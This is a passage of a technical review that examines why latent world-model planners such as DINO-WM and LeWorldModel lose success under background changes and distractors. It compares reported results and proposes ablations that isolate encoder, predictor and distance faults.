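On PointMaze, DINO-WM lost 10% to 40% of its success rate when the background changed. With 50 episodes, a success rate near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the drop to 0.72 could be chance, but the drop to 0.48 is too large to plausibly be chance. The 2.5% loss with moving dots amounts to one episode. JEPA-Bisim's apparent gain from 0.78 to 0.86 with a large colour change amounts to four episodes and is probably also noise.

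Domain randomisation reduced DINO-WM's average loss from 21.5% to 7.8%. DINOv2 stayed frozen, so the improvement must have come from the predictor. The remaining losses came from the two large changes. Toso and colleagues note that the training images did not cover the large gradient. This fits the earlier finding that augmentation works best when it includes the changes the agent will meet.

For PushT, both planners trained on only 1,000 samples, which explains why DINO-WM's success rate in the unaltered scene was 0.48 rather than the 0.90 that Zhou and colleagues reported. Altering the scene reduced that rate by 47.6% on average, compared with 7.8% for JEPA-Bisim. JEPA-Bisim started lower, so its absolute advantage was smaller, with 83 successes in 250 episodes across the five altered scenes against 63 for DINO-WM. DINO-WM was still slightly ahead under the two milder changes.

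The moving dots that hardly affected the maze planner reduced DINO-WM's success on PushT by three quarters. Robustness to a distractor on one task is therefore poor evidence of robustness on another, even with the same frozen encoder. The small training set may have contributed to the drop, but Toso and colleagues do not report the same comparison with more data.

One comparison supports using pretrained features. When Toso and colleagues trained a visual encoder from scratch, their method lost 29.4% of its success on average on PointMaze. With DINOv2 it gained 3.1%, with SimDINOv2 it lost 3.0%, and with iBOT it did not change. However, SimDINOv2's success rate was only 0.40 on the usual background, so its performance was stable but poor. Pretraining evidently provides something that the small network can use. DINO-WM's losses suggest that comparing all the raw patch tokens uses it poorly.

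Toso and colleagues do not specify whether the goal image had the same new background as the current view. If it did, the tests don't cover a goal photograph taken in another room. The models also received readings from the agent's own sensors, which a new background can't affect, so a camera-only system might do worse.

Planning settings affected success about as much as some of the background changes did. When JEPA-Bisim planned 25 steps ahead instead of five, its success rate rose from 0.78 to 0.94 on the usual background, from 0.80 to 0.94 with the slight change, and from 0.76 to 0.88 with the colour gradient.

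### DINO-WM's baseline on Push-T

The stable-worldmodel platform provides a second set of tests on the same block-pushing task. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, the February version of the platform's paper, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of DINO-WM and changed one property of the scene at a time. They report a success rate of 94% with no change and 10% with a new background colour, so the new background appears to cause almost total failure.

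However, the two figures come from different kinds of goals. The 94% is for goals from expert demonstrations. According to the paper's text, success fell to 12% when the goals came from recordings of a random policy, even with no visual change. The May version repeats the scores for every changed property. According to that version, those tests used random-policy goals, and DINO-WM scored 20% on such goals without a visual change.

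The fair comparison is therefore 20% against 10%. The scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per condition. If so, the difference is ten successes against five, which could easily be chance, and the 10% score is one episode below the February baseline of 12%. Most of the apparent drop came from the change of goals.

The May version also tests LeWorldModel and PLDM, a JEPA planner trained from scratch with variance, covariance and inverse dynamics losses. The table gives some of the success rates Maes and colleagues report, all on random-policy goals.

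| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Pusher's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the green marker | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Position of the green marker | 32% | 18% | 4% |

The success rates of LeWorldModel and PLDM fell by nearly nine tenths when the background changed colour. PLDM's inverse dynamics loss did not prevent this drop, which fits the poor results Shi, Zhang and colleagues got on appearances absent from training. DINO-WM's success rate fell little or not at all when the pusher, the block or the marker changed colour. This is consistent with its features depending less on exact colours, but DINO-WM succeeded only one time in five even without these changes, so its success rate could not fall far.

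The marker, a fixed green T on the table, is a distractor because it doesn't indicate where the block should go in this version of the task. Moving it cut DINO-WM's success rate from 20% to 4%. These figures represent only about ten successes against two, but they suggest a limit of the whole approach. A pretrained model may separate objects from the background without identifying which objects matter. The marker has the same shape as the block, so general visual knowledge doesn't help the encoder filter it out.

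Maes and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel with background colours from across the whole colour wheel. Success stayed high when the background was near its usual white or along the green axis, green being the marker's normal colour, but collapsed as the background approached strong red, blue or purple. They suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between foreground and background instead of the geometry of the task.

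In another test, Maes and colleagues added solid squares to the image. Success held up with a few squares but fell rapidly as more were added. They say this pattern holds for all the models, but their appendix suggests that the test covered only LeWorldModel and PLDM, so it provides little evidence about pretrained features. LeWorldModel did much worse in the experiment by Byrd and colleagues, where the moving rectangles were also present in training. A few unfamiliar squares may disturb an encoder less than predictable rectangles that it has learned to encode.

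### Pixel distance against DINO distance

A frozen vision model beat a comparison of raw pixels on only one of two tasks, even though the background varied, which should favor the model. This result comes from the experiment in *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* that the first section mentioned. The planner generates short videos of possible actions and chooses the one least similar to plans that have already failed. The table gives the average number of new plans needed before success, so lower is better.

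| How the planner compares videos | Sliding a brick | Opening a box |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 6.09 | 1.91 |
| DINO distance | 5.56 | 1.65 |
| Pixel distance | 4.89 | 1.79 |
| DINO distance, background masked out | 5.54 | 1.65 |
| Pixel distance, background masked out | 4.53 | 1.65 |

The paper suggests that DINO features discard fine spatial detail, which matters more for the brick task than for the box task. The robot has to push the brick to the right height on a slope so that it slides back and stops in a marked band. The box task is simpler because the robot only has to work out whether the lid lifts or slides. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the whole-image token's poor results on PushT.

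The paper gives no error bars for these tests. In its main experiments, which had 400 trials per task, the standard error was about 0.26 for the brick and 0.10 for the box. If the results in the altered scenes were similarly noisy, the gap between pixels and DINO suggests a real difference for the brick but could be due to chance for the box.

Masking out the background improved results with the pixel distance on both tasks but hardly changed those with the DINO distance. This fits Hiremath's claim that the DINO distance already gives the background little weight. However, all the candidate videos in an attempt start from the same camera image, so the effect of their shared background should mostly cancel when they are compared.

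## Whether the distance fails, or the model and planner around it

When a planner succeeds less often in front of a new background, the latent distance is only one of the things that may have gone wrong. With F for the world model, a planner that scores final states gives a sequence of actions a the cost

C = ‖F(e(s), a) − e(g)‖²

The encoder may misrepresent the current image s or the goal image g. The world model may predict the wrong latent. Or the distance may rank the latents badly even when they are all accurate. An experimenter can find out which fault lowers the success rate by replacing one part at a time with a version that the background can't affect.

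| Possible fault | Replacement that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Encoding of the current image | The latent of a clean rendering of the same state |
| Encoding of the goal image | The latent of a clean rendering of the goal state |
| Prediction | The encoded image of the state each plan actually reaches in the simulator |
| Distance | Another cost computed from the same latents, such as the distance between positions decoded from them |

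If both images show a new wall, replacing only one image's latent with a clean one creates a background difference between the two latents. The experimenter should therefore replace both latents together as well as each one separately.

### Changing or hiding one image

Byrd and colleagues in effect removed the current image from their Cube task by covering the whole scene or moving the camera until the robot was out of view, and success did not change. The task's actions specify how the gripper should move, and a separate solver works out the joint angles, so the planner doesn't need to see the arm. Distractors can then reduce success only by spoiling the goal latent. Byrd and colleagues think this happened to LeWorldModel, whose encoder collapsed.

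Cube is also an insensitive test. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists a 48% success rate for random actions on this task, and a version of LeWorldModel without its guard against collapse reached 53%. LeWorldModel's 42% with two rectangles is therefore close to chance. The hidden-view result doesn't extend to tasks that depend on the current image, such as the ManiSkill one.

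*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests the goal image more directly, by re-rendering LeWorldModel's goal images at exactly the same physical state. On Reacher, success fell from 56.0% to 27.3%. The current image, the world model and the planner were the same, so the drop came from the goal encoding. The re-rendering did not introduce a new background, but this is the closest existing measurement of the effect a mismatched goal photograph can have.

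The size of a pixel change poorly predicts its effect. On PushT, random noise of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 had a negligible effect on planning.

### Prediction error in successful and failed plans

Maes and colleagues used stable-worldmodel to check whether prediction error explains planning failures on PushT. They ran 256 episodes in each of four settings: expert recordings from the training set, held-out expert recordings, random-policy recordings, and random-policy recordings with colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds all varied. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose as the settings became less familiar. But the errors of successful and failed episodes largely overlapped, even with everything varied, and PLDM gave the same result. Maes and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, cause the failures.

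This is good evidence that the average prediction error can't be used to forecast failure. It is weaker evidence that prediction errors don't cause the failures, because the average covers the whole latent and can hide an error in the few directions that represent the task. The average also includes errors that are the same for every candidate plan, which may not change how the plans rank.

A low error doesn't show that the encoder is sound either, because an encoder that copies a fixed background allows perfect prediction but makes planning impossible, as shown in an earlier section.

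Experiments that change only the predictor give a clearer answer. In the test by Toso and colleagues, domain randomisation made DINO-WM more robust without changing its encoder or distance. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) instead updated the predictor during the task. After each step, the system trained the predictor on the transitions it had just observed, then restored the original model before the next task. The test shifts included blur, darkening and hue changes, as well as new object shapes and altered physics.

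With the encoder frozen, this raised success by 6.9 percentage points on average. Adding a second loss, which favours models that predict the candidate plans will end near the goal, raised the gain to 13.5 points. Part of the benefit was unrelated to visual change, because the prediction loss alone also improved PushT by 0.7 to 14.8 points in unaltered scenes. In TwoRoom, both versions made planning worse under visual corruption.

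These gains also do not prove that the predictor was the original problem. An unfamiliar background can cause the encoder to give the predictor a latent outside its training data, and retraining the predictor then compensates for a fault in the encoder. This may have happened on PushT with recoloured objects, where the prediction loss raised success by 2.7 points when it updated only the predictor and by 6.4 points when it also updated the encoder.

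### Removing unfamiliar objects before prediction

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, repaired the input instead of the model. Their robot had to put a green pepper into a pan in a toy kitchen, with objects in view that it hadn't seen in training, such as a kettle, a cardboard box and a pressure cooker. A trained policy proposed plans, DINO-WM predicted their outcomes, and a decoder turned the predicted latents into images. A vision-language model then used these images to choose the best plan.

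The method, ReOI, adds these steps:

1. Predict a few steps ahead and ask a vision-language model which objects become distorted or vanish.
2. Cut those objects out of the current image and fill in the gaps.
3. Predict again from the repaired image.
4. Paste the objects back into the predicted pictures at the right depth, so that the model choosing a plan can see possible collisions.

Successes rose from two in ten trials to seven, and collisions fell from four to one. If the two methods were equally good, a difference in success at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

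No latent distance ranked the plans, so one could not have caused the original failures, which must have arisen in encoding, predicting or judging the pictures. Chen and colleagues also compared predicted and real pictures after removing the unfamiliar objects from both. The similarity score, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.63 to 0.79, so the kettle and the box had also worsened the predictions for the robot and the pepper.

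This points to encoding or prediction but doesn't show which, because the repair changes the image before both. Some of the gain may also come from the fourth step, which pastes the objects back into the predictions. DINO-WM sometimes erased an obstacle from its predictions, and pasting it back allowed the vision-language model to reject a collision. Testing a version that pastes the objects back without removing them from the input would show how much that step contributes. The objects were not pure distractors, since the robot could hit them.

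### Replacing only the distance

The strongest evidence against the distance itself comes from clean images. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied LeWorldModel in TwoRoom. A linear map from the latent explained 99.8% of the variance in the agent's position. Yet planning by latent distance succeeded only 1.7% of the time on a set of distant goals with a limit of 50 actions.

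They then kept the encoder, the world model and the search procedure, and changed only the cost:

| Cost | Success |
|---|---|
| Full latent distance | 1.7% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 94.2% |
| Distance in the two latent directions used to decode position | 90.8% |
| Distance in all the other directions | 1.7% |

The two position directions made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance, compared with about 1% if all 192 directions counted equally. The position was therefore in the latent but had almost no effect on which plan the planner chose. A much larger search didn't help, reaching only 2.5%.

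Decoding positions requires position labels, so Li and colleagues also trained a small network that needs none. It takes two latents from the same recording and estimates how many time steps separate them. The planner then minimizes this estimate. On their main set of distant goals, success rose from 7.0% to 96.7%, and with PLDM as the world model it rose from 32.7% to 84.0%. Success fell to zero when they shuffled the time labels, so the extra network alone doesn't explain the gain. The gain also depends on the recordings. In one test, success was 100% when the recordings covered the doorway well and zero when they rarely covered it.

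Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same fault in another copy of LeWorldModel. The model's predictions 75 steps ahead had 19% of the error of a baseline that assumes nothing moves, and the planner looked at most 25 steps ahead. But the latent distance averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.0 at 60 to 80 units, and 19.9 beyond 150, so past a certain point, moving away from the goal could lower the latent distance. Of 37 failed episodes, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began. Planning with a learned time-based objective raised success on goals 100 steps away from 26% to 98%.

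Singh also shows how faults can combine. With the official LeWorldModel weights, the time-based cost reached 34%, while decoded position reached 70%. That model's predicted latents differed more from the latents of real images. A cost network trained only on real images had 74% more error on predicted latents, and even one trained on both kinds did no better than 34%. A new background could cause the same problem, because it too produces latents that the cost network hasn't seen.

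None of these tests had distractors, so a latent distance can fail without them. The tests also suggest that a distractor could do harm by changing the distance only slightly. If position makes up 0.6% of the squared distance, a background error that differs between plans by 1% of the total can outweigh it.

The fault is less severe in some other tasks. Bhosikar and colleagues re-rendered 4,000 PushT scenes, changing one thing at a time. Moving the block by one pixel shifted LeWorldModel's latent by 0.82 on average, about three times as much as moving the agent by one pixel. Giving one scene the block pose of another reproduced 99% of the squared distance between the two. But the distance levels off here too, since moving the block by 32 pixels already produced 88% of the distance between unrelated scenes. This fits Li and colleagues' PushT results, where learned costs brought no significant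 gain for goals 25 steps away but raised success from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps away.

Two related methods are harder to use as evidence about the distance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) raised success on the Wall task from 52.8% to 83.6% in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, but they also retrained the encoder and world model. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* keeps both fixed while learning a cost, but it addresses reachability rather than background changes.

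### When the planner can't look far enough ahead

A planner can also fail with no encoder involved. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the world model with the simulator and ranked plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. The planner looked five steps ahead. Across 16 manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away but in 41% when the target was 20 steps away, almost the same as the 40% it achieved with a learned world model.

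Using the score assumes that every good action brings the robot closer to the target, but a robot may have to move its gripper away first to grasp something. A test of distractors should therefore use goals the planner can reach without distractors. Otherwise, many episodes will fail whatever the background, leaving little room for distractors to lower the success rate.

### Whether the distance ranks plans by real progress

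Wang, Zuo and colleagues call a latent space decision-metric aligned if, for any two plans, the one with the lower latent cost is also the one that really ends closer to the goal. Their measure of this, Plan-Real Spearman, works as follows:

1. For one start and one goal, draw 64 random action sequences.
2. Compute the latent cost of each with the world model.
3. Run each in the simulator and measure how far the final state is from the goal state.
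4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.
5. Average over 30 pairs of start and goal.

They also measured the correlation among the 30 best plans left at the end of the cross-entropy search. The table shows results on PushT after one pass through the training data. DA-LeWM is their version of LeWorldModel, with an inverse dynamics loss and another loss for predicting the action from the current and goal latents.

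| Model | Random plans | Best 30 plans | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel without SIGReg | 0.031 | −0.102 | 2.0% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.280 | 0.036 | 49.3% |
| With inverse dynamics loss | 0.420 | −0.089 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.412 | −0.011 | 92.7% |

Linear probes recover the state and the actions about equally well from the last three models, so the differences in success don't come from missing information. How well the models rank random plans doesn't fully explain those differences either, since DA-LeWM ranked plans no better than the model with only the inverse dynamics loss but succeeded far more often. Among the best plans, no model's distance did much to identify which was really closest to the goal.

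On PushT, the measure of real progress is itself flawed. It includes the agent's velocity, which a single goal image can't show. It also adds positions, which range over 512 units, to the block's angle in radians without rescaling. The angle therefore barely affects the measure, although success requires it to be within 20 degrees of the goal.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues applied the measure only to clean images. Their theory does suggest how visual change would enter. Let c be a plan's true final distance from the goal and C′ its latent distance before squaring. If the encoder stretches distances between states by a factor between μ and L, and the prediction error is at most ε, then

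μc − ε ≤ C′ ≤ Lc + ε

The proof assumes that the goal latent comes from an ordinary rendering of the goal state. If a different background shifts that latent by a vector δ, the triangle inequality widens the range to

μc − ε − ‖δ‖ ≤ C′ ≤ Lc + ε + ‖δ‖

This is a worst case, because a shift that affects every plan equally may leave their order unchanged.

### Whether the goal image shares the new background

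When the current and goal images share a background, its effect on the distance between them largely cancels. A test with matching backgrounds can therefore reveal collapse, lost task information and poor predictions, but not the extra distance that a goal photograph from another room would add.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues always matched the two images, and Toso and colleagues do not say whether they did. Byrd and colleagues do not say whether their goal images contained rectangles. If they did, the rectangles would usually be in different places from those in the current view, so the gap would vary over the episode. In stable-worldmodel, each altered factor is a fixed distractor because it stays constant within an episode, but the goal image may or may not share it. The low success rates in these tests are therefore weak evidence about mismatched goals.

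### Swapping only the background

A decisive test would extend the second section's direct test from states to plans. It would hold the physical state fixed, swap only the background, and record both the distance and the ranking of plans. None of the experiments described so far reports both. In a simulator, it could run as follows:

1. Choose a start and a goal within the planner's reach, and render each in front of backgrounds A and B.
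2. Draw one set of plans and run them all to find out where they really end. The background doesn't affect the physics, so these outcomes hold for every condition.
3. Compute each plan's latent cost for all four combinations of start and goal background.
4. Record how much the costs change, how well they rank the plans by true progress, and how far the chosen plan ends from the goal.
5. Repeat the ranking with encoded images of the true final states, in the same background as the start, in place of the predictions.

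Swapping only the goal's background doesn't change the predictions, so any change in the ranking comes from the goal encoding. Swapping only the start's background changes the current latent and everything the model predicts from it. If the ranking then recovers in step 5, the predictions made from that latent are at fault. If it stays poor, the encoder represents states badly in front of the new background. If the ranking is poor even with background A throughout and true final images, the distance fails without any distractor. Computing another cost from the same latents would then show whether they contain the information needed for planning.

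The distance and the ranking need separate records because one can change without the other. Let z_A and z_B be the goal latents for the two backgrounds, and let δ = z_A − z_B. For a plan with predicted final latent ẑ,

‖ẑ − z_B‖² = ‖ẑ − z_A‖² + 2(ẑ − z_A)·δ + ‖δ‖²

The last term is the same for every plan. The difference in cost between two plans, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, changes by 2(ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)·δ, so the swap affects their order only if they differ along the direction in which the goal latent moved. Suppose their costs are 4 and 9 and the swap moves the goal latent by 10. If the plans don't differ along that direction, both costs change by the same amount and the order stays the same. If they differ by 0.3 along it, the gap between their costs changes by 6, which is enough to reverse the order.

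The change in distance also needs a scale. On PushT, the one-pixel block shift measured by Bhosikar and colleagues could provide one, at least for small changes. A background swap that moves the goal latent by 0.82 moves it as far as shifting the block by one pixel does, though not necessarily in the same direction.
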